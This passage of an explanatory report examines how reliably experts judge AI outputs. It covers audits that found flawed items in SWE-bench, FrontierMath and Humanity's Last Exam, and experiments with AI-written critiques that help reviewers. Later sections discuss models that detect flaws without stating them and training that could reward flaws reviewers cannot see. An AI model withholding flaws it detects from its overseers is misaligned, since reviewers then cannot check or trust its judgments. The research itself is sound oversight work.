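Asking experts only for objective checks could thus give a developer almost perfectly consistent data, but experts also differ about which checks to choose. These differences would not show up when three graders share one rubric. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) compared how rubrics by different clinicians ranked the same AI-written medical notes. The median rank correlation was between 0.38 and 0.57, where 1 means identical rankings. It was lower in the later experiments, partly because most notes had become similarly good and so were harder to tell apart.

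Experts also have to decide how much a flaw matters. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) studied omissions from AI-written clinical notes. When two successive models from one family graded the severity of 171 omissions without a rubric, kappa was 0.18. With a written severity rubric, two models from different families reached 0.66. Clinicians who checked the rubric gave the same grade in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away. The two kappas come from different pairs of models, so the rubric may not explain the whole difference. Most of this evidence also concerns models rather than experts. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians agreed less on how difficult a question was than on whether an answer was correct.

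Developers can also raise agreement by revising the instructions until experts apply them consistently. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, did this for AI answers about the news. They rewrote the definition or the rating scale where raters kept disagreeing. On a separate test set, agreement between two experts then ranged from 0.69 to 0.83 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. Some of the revisions surely removed confusion, but a narrower definition can also raise agreement by excluding the considerations on which experts differ. Most of the team work at Forum AI, which builds such evaluations, so they have an interest in showing that the method works.

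A rubric can also be wrong. If its author misread a blueprint, graders who follow the rubric will all reject the correct value. Auditors of other datasets have found errors in items that experts had approved.

### What agreement implies about accuracy

When two experts choose between two options and only one is right, disagreement limits their average accuracy, because one of them is wrong each time they disagree. If they agree 71% of the time, their average accuracy is at most 0.71 + 0.29/2, or 85.5%, and they reach this only if they are right every time they agree.

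A more precise estimate requires assumptions. Suppose that each expert is right with probability p on every question and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate A is p² + (1 − p)². Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

With A = 0.71, each expert is right about 82% of the time. The equation has a second solution, 18%, which agreement alone cannot rule out because two experts who are usually wrong agree as often as two who are usually right.

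The estimate changes when some comparisons are harder than others. Suppose that everyone gets 42% of comparisons right because they are obvious, and that experts can only guess on the remaining 58%. They then agree on 0.42 + 0.58/2, which is again 71%, but each is right only 71% of the time. In HealthBench, disagreement is concentrated on borderline replies, which suggests that real data lie between this extreme and uniform difficulty.

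Shared errors reduce accuracy further. Suppose that in 20% of comparisons every expert overlooks the same flaw and prefers the worse answer. The experts always agree on these. To bring overall agreement to 71%, they must be right about 76% of the time on the rest, which makes their overall accuracy 0.8 × 0.76, or 61%. A majority vote of three experts gives these results:

| How 71% agreement arises | Each expert right | Majority of three right |
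|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, equal difficulty | 82% | 92% |
| 42% obvious, 58% guesses | 71% | 71% |
| 20% shared errors, independent errors elsewhere | 61% | 69% |

In the last case, no number of additional votes can raise accuracy above 80%. The predicted benefit of pooling five physicians' verdicts has the same limit, because the Spearman–Brown formula predicts consistency rather than accuracy. Applying any of these figures to GDPval would require a right answer for every comparison, and there may not be one when the two pieces of work are of similar quality.

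The distinction between agreement and performance matters for automated graders, because their developers often use agreement between experts as the standard. GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than experts agreed with one another. Zheng and colleagues trained a small model on physicians' verdicts, and its average macro-F1 against two groups of physicians was 0.826, higher than the 0.772 between the groups themselves. The model may also have learned the errors that the physicians share, so its higher score doesn't make it a better judge of medicine.

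Whether experts share errors depends partly on how they acquired their skill. Goldfarb and colleagues draw on a 2009 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that expert intuition is reliable when a field has regular patterns to learn and the expert has practised for a long time with feedback. A surgeon usually learns whether an operation succeeded, but a physician who grades a chatbot's reply to an invented patient gets no such feedback. If she hears only whether her colleagues agreed, she learns to predict their verdicts.

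### How experts score when they answer themselves

Researchers can also estimate experts' ability by testing them. An early example is GPQA, a 2023 set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, while skilled people from other fields reached 34% even with web access. Language models have since scored higher than the specialists.

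In April 2026, OpenAI published *HealthBench Professional* (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), a comparison for everyday clinical work. It uses conversations that physicians wrote while using ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for medical professionals. The conversations cover consultations, documentation and medical research. Three or more physicians wrote and revised the rubric for each one. For a human baseline, OpenAI also had physicians from the matching specialty write responses, with unlimited time and web access.

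The physicians' responses scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 within ChatGPT for Clinicians scored highest, at 59.0. GPT-5.4 on its own (48.1) and Claude Opus 4.7 (47.0) had much smaller leads over the physicians, Gemini 3.1 Pro (43.8) practically matched them, and Grok 4.2 (36.1) scored lower.

OpenAI had an interest in this result because it released the benchmark together with the product that ranked first. It also selected the conversations, oversaw the rubrics and tested its own models. The grader was GPT-5.4, the OpenAI model inside the winning system. A model may favour answers that resemble its own, and readers cannot tell from the published scores how much this affected the result.

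The selection of examples should have worked against OpenAI. Soskin Hicks and colleagues included examples that were difficult for recent OpenAI models about 3.5 times as often as they occurred in the original pool of 15,079, and in about a third of the examples physicians were deliberately trying to make the model fail. This makes the physicians' lower score more striking, but it also makes the benchmark unrepresentative of ordinary clinical work.

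An outside group has since run the benchmark on newer models. *InclusionMed* (2026) kept the original rubrics and GPT-5.4 as the grader, so its grading standard was not independent, and it compared only models. The ten leading models had a median score of 42.2 on illnesses that affect several body systems, the lowest of 14 categories, and none reached 60. Their weakest skill was gathering and clarifying information, where they met a median of 66.1% of the weighted criteria. Physicians disagreed most about this skill in the earlier HealthBench data, so expert feedback may be noisiest on the skill where models perform worst.

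A low rubric score on ClinConsensus may not mean poor medicine. Zheng and colleagues asked physicians at leading Chinese hospitals to answer 285 of the cases, and a separate group of physicians graded the answers. The answers met only 34% of the criteria, or about 10 out of 30. The 11 models met 39.6% to 52.1% of the criteria across the full benchmark, even though the team had excluded cases on which earlier models scored above 50%. The models' grader, GPT-5.1, was also stricter than the physicians. On a shared set of answers, it marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%.

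An unmet criterion often marks something the answer left out, and a physician may consider a point too obvious to write down. The scores therefore don't show that these physicians were wrong about two thirds of what matters. Models tend to list more possibilities and precautions, which raises their scores under a rubric that rewards explicit coverage. Zheng and colleagues treat the physicians' average as a reference point for coverage and warn against reading it as a threshold for clinical safety.

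Writing an answer is also a different task from judging one. A physician may forget to mention a drug interaction in her own reply and still notice that a model's reply recommends a dangerous combination. The original HealthBench study came closer to testing judgment because some physicians edited model answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, physicians could improve answers from September 2024 models, while those who wrote unaided scored lowest. By April 2025, OpenAI's newer models outscored the physicians. Physicians' edits may still be valuable even if they no longer raise the average score, since removing one dangerous sentence can protect a patient while barely changing a score based on many criteria.

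## Audits of data that experts had already approved

In an audit, researchers have other experts, models or both search for errors in material that experts have already approved. Unlike a study of how often reviewers agree, an audit can expose mistakes that all the original reviewers made.

Auditors need an advantage over the first reviewers, such as more time, different knowledge, a model that points out possible flaws, or the ability to run the code. Otherwise the audit is only another measure of agreement between reviewers. Auditors can also be wrong, so their findings are most convincing when they can prove an error, for instance by showing that a correct program fails a test.

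Most published audits examine benchmarks, the sets of tasks developers use to compare models. Checking a benchmark task differs from judging a model's answer, but similar specialists do both. Benchmark creators often look for questions that are hard even for specialists, so the error rates found in benchmarks may not apply to ordinary annotation.

### ChatGPT answers rated "flawless"

McAleese and colleagues audited real training data by running CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT answers that an annotator had rated "flawless". Most of the answers were not code, although CriticGPT had been trained mainly on code with planted bugs. Whenever it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with access to the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had identified a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a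 second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

The 24% applies only to answers in which the critic reported a problem, while the 6% applies to "flawless" answers in general, so these figures don't show that critiques make reviewers four times as good at finding flaws. Suppose there are 1,000 "flawless" answers, of which second reviewers without critiques would downgrade 60. If the critic reports problems in 250 of them, reviewers with critiques also downgrade 60, but they review 750 fewer answers. If it reports problems in 800, they downgrade 192. McAleese and colleagues do not say how many answers the critic flagged.

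The effect of reading the critique is also unclear. The flagged answers were probably worse than average, so contractors might have downgraded, say, 15% of them without a critique. Contractors may also be more likely to see a problem after reading a critique that describes one. The researchers could not check the new judgements against known errors, because nobody had planted errors in these answers.

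Still, the audit found hundreds of apparent errors in data that annotators had judged perfect, which suggests that a critic can help developers decide which answers to review again. The reward model that scored critiques made this more efficient. When McAleese and colleagues prioritised answers with high-scoring critiques, they were more likely to catch a problem and saw fewer hallucinated ones.

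### Programming tasks that reject correct code

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, tests whether models can repair real software from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model receives a description of a problem and the code as it was before the project's developers fixed it. Its repair must pass hidden tests, including those the developers wrote for their own fix. If a test is faulty, a correct repair can count as a failure.

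OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an unusually strict attempt to remove flawed tasks. OpenAI recruited 93 developers with Python experience, who first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks labelled by its own engineers. Three developers separately reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI excluded any task to which at least one of them seriously objected. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI selected 500 of the rest. It acknowledged that the rule probably discarded some good tasks. The developers did not necessarily know the projects beforehand, but they had time to study the code.

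By early 2026, progress on these 500 tasks had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the cause was the models or the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every issue they raised. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

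The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the 138 tasks, was a test that required unnecessary implementation details. For example, one task is to change a tool that draws diagrams of programs. The hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, but that name isn't in the task description, so a working change that uses another name fails as soon as the tests load. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. In one case, the project's developers had fixed three problems with a mathematical function at once. Only one of the problems is in the task description, and models often fix it correctly but fail the tests for the other two. Another 5.1% of tasks had other flaws.

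OpenAI recommended that developers instead use SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. Deng and Da (2025) state in *SWE-Bench Pro* that people verified all its tasks and added enough context to make them solvable. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after auditing the 731 public tasks. An automated filter first examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken (OpenAI, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*).

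OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In the first, AI agents searched the projects' files, ran tests and investigated failed attempts, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review classified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the 731. In the second, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. The engineers formed their own opinions before seeing the models' analysis, which made them less likely to simply adopt it.

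The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little and can let an incomplete repair pass. This was the problem engineers chose most often in 9.4% of the 731 tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. OpenAI concludes that the agents' review was conservative. But the agents could also consult the surrounding code to work out what a vague description meant, and the engineers may have called some descriptions incomplete that a programmer on the project would have understood.

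Models can pass some broken tasks. The best models' pass rate on the 731 tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% (about 587 tasks) in eight months. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, leaving 482, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 tasks they had judged broken. Weak tests were the main fault in only about 69 tasks, so the model must also have passed some with other faults. It may have guessed the missing requirements or remembered them from training, or the engineers may have been too strict.

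### Questions with wrong reference answers

Checking a mathematical answer can take an expert days. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mathematicians wrote the problems, and others reviewed them for correctness and ambiguity. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve. Epoch AI originally had a random sample reviewed a second time and reported that about one problem in 20 needed correction.

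A later audit found far more errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before releasing a corrected set. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June update corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. The share was similar for the main set (128 of 300) and the hardest problems (19 of 50).

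If the second reviewers had been looking for the same kinds of error, they would have noticed only about one in eight. The comparison is rough because the update may include smaller corrections that the reviewers would have let pass, and Epoch's changelog does not sort corrections by type. Still, the large difference fits the theory that confirming a specific error is easier than searching for one.

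*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers many more fields and drew its questions from a long list of outside contributors. The expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used its agent Crow and independent experts to audit the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. One question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the official answer is oganesson. FutureHouse objected that only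 five atoms of oganesson have ever been made, that it is probably a solid, and that published figures for the Earth's noble gases do not include it.

The exam's organisers later ran their own review of a subset of questions in biology, chemistry and health. They reported that experts disputed about 18% of the answers, and that the figure would have been 25% if one expert's objection had been enough to count an answer as disputed. An audit's error rate therefore depends partly on how many experts have to object.

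Ríos links the high error rate to the organisers' decision to keep only questions that leading models got wrong. A model that answers correctly will appear to fail if the official answer is wrong, so faulty questions are more likely to be kept. Suppose 10% of submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and models solve 80% of the sound questions but match a wrong official answer only 2% of the time. Of 1,000 submissions, the organisers would keep 180 sound questions and 98 faulty ones, raising the share of faulty questions from 10% to 35%. To prevent this, reviewers would have to check the surviving questions more carefully than ordinary ones.

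*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest re-verification and covers all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists checked each question, its official answer and its explanation. Several models also attempted every question repeatedly, which showed where their answers conflicted with the official one. Experts at the Chinese company Alibaba then made the final decision. They approved 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams proposed repairs to questions that seemed fixable, and the experts accepted 1,143 revised versions and classified the other 689 questions as uncertain.

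Far fewer than 1,143 questions had a wrong answer, because many revisions corrected only the explanation, which does not affect a model's score. The share of questions whose wording or official answer changed can be estimated from the models' scores. On the changed text-only questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, or about 38 percentage points. Across the whole text-only exam, it rose by about 10 points. If its accuracy on all other questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up 10/38, or about 26%, of that exam. The same calculation for the other six models gives between 24% and 29%.

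Zhai and colleagues take the rise in scores as evidence that the revisions are correct, which is partly circular. If auditors look most closely at questions where models reject the official answer, and sometimes adopt the models' answer, scores will go up even when the models are wrong. Giving experts the final say reduces this risk but does not remove it, because they had seen the models' answers.

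The type of flaw varied by field. Among questions that did not pass unchanged, 36.8% in mathematics and 38.2% in biology and medicine had an invalid official answer. Most of the remaining mathematics answers were valid. In physics, engineering and the humanities, the reviewers more often could not decide. This was partly because Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in fields where they thought experts could settle what was correct, which excluded engineering and the humanities.

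### How the choice of items affects the error rate

The audits' headline percentages are hard to compare because the auditors chose items in different ways. The highest, 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified, comes from tasks that a model often failed. A test that rejects correct code makes models fail, so such tests should be much more common among these tasks than among the rest.

The audit found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it covered, or about 82. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, 82 of 500, or 16%, would be flawed. This is the minimum if the auditors were right. If 10% of the other tasks were also flawed, the total would be about 118, or 24%. The audit provides no basis for choosing between these figures.

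A task can also be flawed even if a model solves it. Tests that check too little make a task easier, so an audit of failures will tend to miss them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called edit_only that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned this setting and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. The model had probably learned this in training.

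The SWE-bench Pro figures are also minimums, because the engineers and agents reviewed only the 286 tasks that the filter had flagged. The audits of FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam covered every item in their chosen sets, so they avoid this problem.

| Set | Items the auditors reviewed | Result | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, which a model often failed | about 82 flawed | at least 16% |
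| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | 286 of 731, which a filter had flagged | 200 or 249 broken | at least 27% or 34% |
| FrontierMath | all 350 | 147 corrected or removed | 42% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text-only chemistry and biology | all 321 | literature contradicts the answer | about 30% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, all fields | all 2,500 | wording or answer changed | about 26% of text-only questions (estimate) |

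The 16% minimum also allows a rough estimate of how often each of the original developers missed a flawed task. About 539 of the 1,699 tasks passed the 2024 screening. If 16% of these were flawed, all three developers missed the flaws in about 88 tasks. If half of the 1,160 rejected tasks were also flawed, there were 668 flawed tasks at the start, and 13% of them passed all three developers. Assuming the developers' mistakes were independent, each missed about half of the flawed tasks, since 0.51³ is 0.13. If every rejection was justified, the same calculation gives about 41%.

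The three developers may instead have missed the same flaws for a shared reason, such as unfamiliarity with the project. The 2026 audit can't distinguish these cases, but it shows that three approvals and a rule favouring rejection were not enough to keep out all flawed data.

### Which errors a critique could have exposed

None of these audits tested whether critiques would have helped the original reviewers, but the examples suggest that it depends on why the reviewers missed an error.

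Faulty tests are probably the easiest case for a critic. It could point out that the tests import get_annotation, which isn't in the description, and a developer unfamiliar with the project could confirm this with a text search. For a test that checks too little, the critic could supply an incomplete fix that passes. In both cases, the reviewer can check the claim without trusting the critic. OpenAI suggested in 2024 that work like CriticGPT might help check benchmarks, and the filter for SWE-bench Pro later did a similar job.

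Ambiguous tasks are harder to review. Someone who has seen the official solution may not notice that the task description permits another one, and a critic can describe that alternative. The reviewer must then decide whether a competent specialist would have understood what the author meant. This requires knowledge of the field's conventions, and experts who understand the critique may still disagree.

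Sometimes the expert who wrote the answer held a mistaken belief. One question that Zhai and colleagues corrected concerns speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model should accept a piece if both models are identical. The official answer was "less than always", on the grounds that different calculations on a graphics chip produce slightly different numbers. But in theory the probability of acceptance is the smaller of 1 and the ratio of the two models' probabilities for that piece. For identical models the ratio is 1, so the second model always accepts. A critique could have made this short argument, and a computer scientist could have checked it. In a chemistry question, the author had used incorrect molecular masses, so the stated total was impossible, which a critic could have shown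 with a simple sum.

A critique is less useful when the critic shares the expert's mistaken belief, because the critic may then confirm the error. FutureHouse examined a question about how long an opened glass ampoule's contents remain usable. The official answer is one hour, but FutureHouse and an independent expert concluded from the relevant standard that the contents must be used immediately. They thought the confusion probably came from a presentation available online, and noted that AI research tools often repeat the same wrong answer.

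Reviewers who rush can miss any of these errors. The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam had a few minutes per question, which might have been enough to check a comment that oganesson is probably not a gas, but would not have been enough to check a disputed step in a research-level proof. For such problems, a reviewer needs a precise critique and the time to work through it.

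## The first experiment: critiques of summaries

An audit can show that reviewers overlooked an error, but only an experiment can show whether a critique would have helped them find it. OpenAI's work on critique assistance began with such an experiment in 2022, when Saunders and colleagues had people look for flaws in summaries with and without comments from a model. The results cannot be applied directly to physicians or programmers, because newer models have replaced the ones used and the annotators were fluent English speakers whom OpenAI paid by the hour, not specialists in any field. The experiment's lasting contribution is its design, especially having someone write down a flaw before reviewers look for it.

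### How the experiment worked

The task was to summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a short story or the duties of a ministry. The texts were stories, Wikipedia entries and web articles, mostly news. For the experiment, the researchers chose longer passages of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words, where they expected help to make more difference.

For each question, a model wrote one summary, and an annotator wrote an honest one and then a misleading one. The misleading summary had a flaw that was clearly wrong but took readers a long time to notice. Six annotators who had not seen the text each reviewed one summary, so every summary had one reviewer with AI critiques and one without. With no time limit, they listed as many flaws as they could find, marked how severe each was, and rated the summary from 1 to 7.

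Reviewers in the assisted group saw up to eight critiques. Each critique had a score, which was the model's own estimate of how likely a person was to find it valid and helpful. Reviewers could copy a critique into their own list with one click and edit it there.

The same model wrote both the summaries and the critiques. It had learned both tasks by imitating human examples, without the reinforcement learning that OpenAI later used for CriticGPT. Saunders and colleagues trained it on the two tasks together so that any information it had about mistakes in its summaries would also be available when it wrote critiques. The human examples came from the same pool of annotators who took part in the experiment, so the critiques partly showed each reviewer what her colleagues might have noticed.

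### More flaws, including false ones

Reviewers who were given critiques listed about 50% more flaws than unassisted reviewers. They found fault with 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for the unassisted group, and their average rating was 4.9 instead of 5.6. They found more flaws at every level of severity, but most of the additional flaws were minor. Most of the model's critiques were about omissions. In an earlier trial, reviewers listed 0.74 flaws per summary unaided, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight, and took about six minutes in each case.

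These figures alone don't show that the assisted reviewers had better judgment. Most of the flaws they listed came from the model, and they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. The critiques may have been good, but a reviewer who believed every comment would also list more flaws, edit few critiques and give lower ratings.

To separate real finds from false comments that reviewers had accepted, Saunders and colleagues asked the writer of each misleading summary to record the flaw they had put in. The writer later checked whether the reviewers' lists included it and judged whether each critique was valid. Accepting a false comment could not raise the count of recorded flaws found.

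| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer found the recorded flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of listed critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid critiques per summary (calculated) | about 0.23 | about 0.39 |

Both detection rates have a standard error of five percentage points. If they are independent, the 95% interval for the improvement runs from about 4 to 32 points, so critiques probably helped, but by an uncertain amount. Even with critiques, reviewers missed more than half of the recorded flaws.

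The share of valid critiques barely changed, which is evidence that annotators did not accept the AI's critiques uncritically. But the lists were longer, so they contained more false claims. The bottom row of the table, calculated from the number of valid critiques and their share, shows an increase of about 70% in invalid critiques per summary. A false claim does little harm if the developer has a second person check it, but if each claim lowers a summary's rating, good summaries will be rated too low.

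The check also covers only the misleading summaries. Nobody had recorded the flaws in the model's own summaries, so it is unclear how much of the increase from 54% to 78% came from finding real flaws. In addition, only one person judged each critique, and the text it criticised was their own.

An example that Saunders and colleagues drew at random shows how uneven the help could be. An honest summary stated that Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs tries to prevent offences by the police and its own staff. In the misleading version, the writer replaced the police with judges. The unassisted reviewer listed two omissions but missed this change. The assisted reviewer adopted a critique that identified the change, but listed neither omission. Both reviewers rated the misleading summary 5 out of 7. The two versions also said that the prosecutor's office protects ordinary citizens. A reviewer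 of the honest version noticed that the source text doesn't list this duty, but neither reviewer of the misleading version did.

### Why listing flaws replaced comparisons

RLHF usually relies on comparisons, and the researchers first tried to improve those. They used the combined verdict of five unassisted people as the standard, and tested whether critiques brought a single person closer to it. Human-written critiques produced a statistically significant improvement. Model-written critiques made comparisons faster, but the gain in accuracy was small and could have been noise. Detecting any effect took much more labelling, so the researchers dropped the task and asked people to list flaws instead.

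The standard may be part of the difficulty. If all five people overlook a flaw that an assisted reviewer notices, her correct choice counts as an error. But the switch also means that the main experiment measured an intermediate step. Finding more flaws should help people choose the better answer, but it may not if most of the additional flaws are minor.

When annotators compared two critiques, they agreed about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared two answers. This is some evidence against the argument that checking a critique is easier than judging an answer. But the result may reflect the task more than critiques in general, since comparing the usefulness of two comments is harder than deciding whether one is true. Summaries are also easy to judge. People needed at most ten minutes for each one, and Saunders and colleagues warn that positive results on an easy task might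 not recur on harder ones.

### Detecting a flaw without stating it

A critic model helps a reviewer only with the flaws it states. To find out how many it leaves unstated, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities of the same model: writing an answer (generation), estimating the probability that an answer contains a flaw without naming one (discrimination), and naming a flaw (critique).

They put these abilities on a common scale by measuring the quality of the answers each one selects. The model writes two answers to the same question. The generator's score is their average quality, which is what a random pick would give. For the discriminator, the researchers select the answer that the model considers less likely to be flawed. For the critic, the model critiques each answer, a person judges whether the critiques are valid and how severe the flaws are, and the researchers select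 the answer with the less serious flaw. The gap between two abilities is the difference in quality between the answers they select.

One measure of quality is how often the selected answer beats a random pick from the same pair, with ties counting as half a win. A method that chooses the better answer with probability a scores 0.25 + a/2, because half the time the random pick is the same answer. Random choice scores 50% and perfect choice 75%. If the discriminator chose correctly 80% of the time and the critic 66% of the time, they would score 65% and 58%, a gap of seven points.

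On summaries, the discriminator did better than the critic. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the gap between detecting flaws and stating them stayed roughly constant with model size. Showing a person eight critiques of each answer improved the selection, though it still seemed worse than the discriminator's.

Among the artificial tasks, the discriminator was also ahead on 3-SAT puzzles, but the critic was ahead on addition and on multiple-choice questions about a text. A critic can have this advantage because an outside check removes its false claims, so it can guess without being penalised for errors. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the gaps depend on the task and that it isn't clear whether developers can generally close the gap between detecting a flaw and stating it.

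The gap could exist even if the model reported every specific flaw it found. The discriminator might detect the style of a careless writer and rate the summary as poor on that basis. The rating would often be right, but it would not identify a specific flaw for a critique to describe.

Whatever its cause, the gap limits what a reviewer can learn from the model. A developer could show her the discriminator's estimate, but "85% likely to be flawed" gives her nothing to check. She can only ignore the number or trust it, and trusting it leaves the judgment to the model. Training can make this worse if a developer rewards a model for answers in which assisted reviewers find no flaw, because this discourages flaws that the critic can explain but not those it can only detect.

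### The gap in newer models

The closest recent measurement comes from *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which collected 888 AI-written mathematical proofs. Experts marked the step where each invalid proof fails. Models then judged the proofs and explained their verdicts. Another model compared these explanations with the experts' analysis, and its assessments agreed with those of human experts 96.7% of the time.

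| Model | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected with a correct explanation | Valid proofs wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 73.3% | 55.1% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 39.1% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 3.6% |

Across all the models and settings tested, the rejection rate was an average of 12.3 percentage points lower when rejections counted only if the explanation was also right. About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete reason. A mathematician who checked the reason and found it false might accept the invalid proof.

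General strictness may explain some of this gap. GPT-5.5 rejected 21.1% of the valid proofs, so it may reject a similar share of invalid ones without detecting the decisive error. That would be enough to explain its gap of 18.2 points. It would not fully explain Gemini's gap of 9.9 points, because Gemini rejected only 6% of valid proofs. A small gap also doesn't show that a model is a good critic. Claude Opus 4.8 almost always had the right reason when it correctly rejected a proof, but it accepted most of the invalid ones.

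Correct verdicts with poor reasons are also common when models compare two answers, where guessing is right half the time. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked models' critiques against those of human annotators. They found that 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with flawed critiques. In mathematical problems with many possible answers, models rarely reached the right one through invalid reasoning.

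Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared the reasons 19 models gave for their choices with those of human experts. Even the best models gave only about 40% of the experts' reasons. In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Both o3 and its smaller relative o3-mini chose the better answer, so a reviewer who read only their verdicts could not have told them apart. But o3 pointed out that the other answer was too long and never named the product, while o3-mini praised emojis and a heading that mentioned the limit. The 40% probably understates how many real flaws models can name, because a model may point out a flaw that the human annotator did not mention.

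*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using planted errors. But its estimates of how often a correct verdict came with a supporting reason are too imprecise to rank the models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was 86%, with an interval from 57% to 100%. The results on omissions are more informative. On a set of deliberately difficult pairs, the same model chose correctly 76% of the time overall, but only 37% when the worse answer had left out an important qualification. Critics with this weakness would be least useful for catching omissions, where there is no suspicious sentence to point to.

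These studies infer from a model's verdict whether it detected an error. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examines models' internal activity instead. Researchers inserted mistakes into the models' written reasoning, and the models sometimes still reached the correct answer without mentioning the mistake or the correction. Their internal activity differed in these cases, and by changing it the researchers could influence how well the models detected errors. This is more direct evidence that a model can detect an error without mentioning it, although the models were solving problems, not writing critiques for a reader.

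The results look more favourable when models' ability to critique answers is compared with their ability to produce them. Marro and colleagues tested eight models, which answered between 16% and 99% of questions correctly. As critics, all eight agreed with a much stronger model on 88% to 96% of verdicts, and the weakest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, agreed on 95%. These figures may overstate how good weak critics are, since it is easy to agree about an answer that is plainly wrong. For factual knowledge, *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that models were reliably better at verifying than at generating only within a certain range of exposure to the facts in training.

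Developers can create part of the gap by rewarding a critic only for its verdict. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) explains that a model that scores a flawed proof correctly can earn the full reward even if it invents the problems it reports. Its developers therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported problems exist and justify the score, and used its assessment in the critic's reward. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) uses a similar rule to test whether models notice that an answer cites an outdated document. A model gets credit only if it names the document and gives the right reason, just as a critique of a misleading summary can be checked for the recorded flaw.

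## Experiments with critiques of computer code

In 2024, OpenAI tested AI-written critiques again, this time on computer code and with reviewers who could program. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT by RLHF and tested it with the contractors who label ChatGPT's training data. Their study was the founding one on critique assistance for specialised work. CriticGPT was built on GPT-4, which newer models have long surpassed, so its scores show how well critics performed in 2024.

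### Planting bugs to train a critic

The researchers took real requests and answers from ChatGPT's training pipeline, choosing answers that were at least half Python. A contractor edited the code to add a subtle bug, then wrote a description of the bug as if she had caught it while reviewing a colleague's work.

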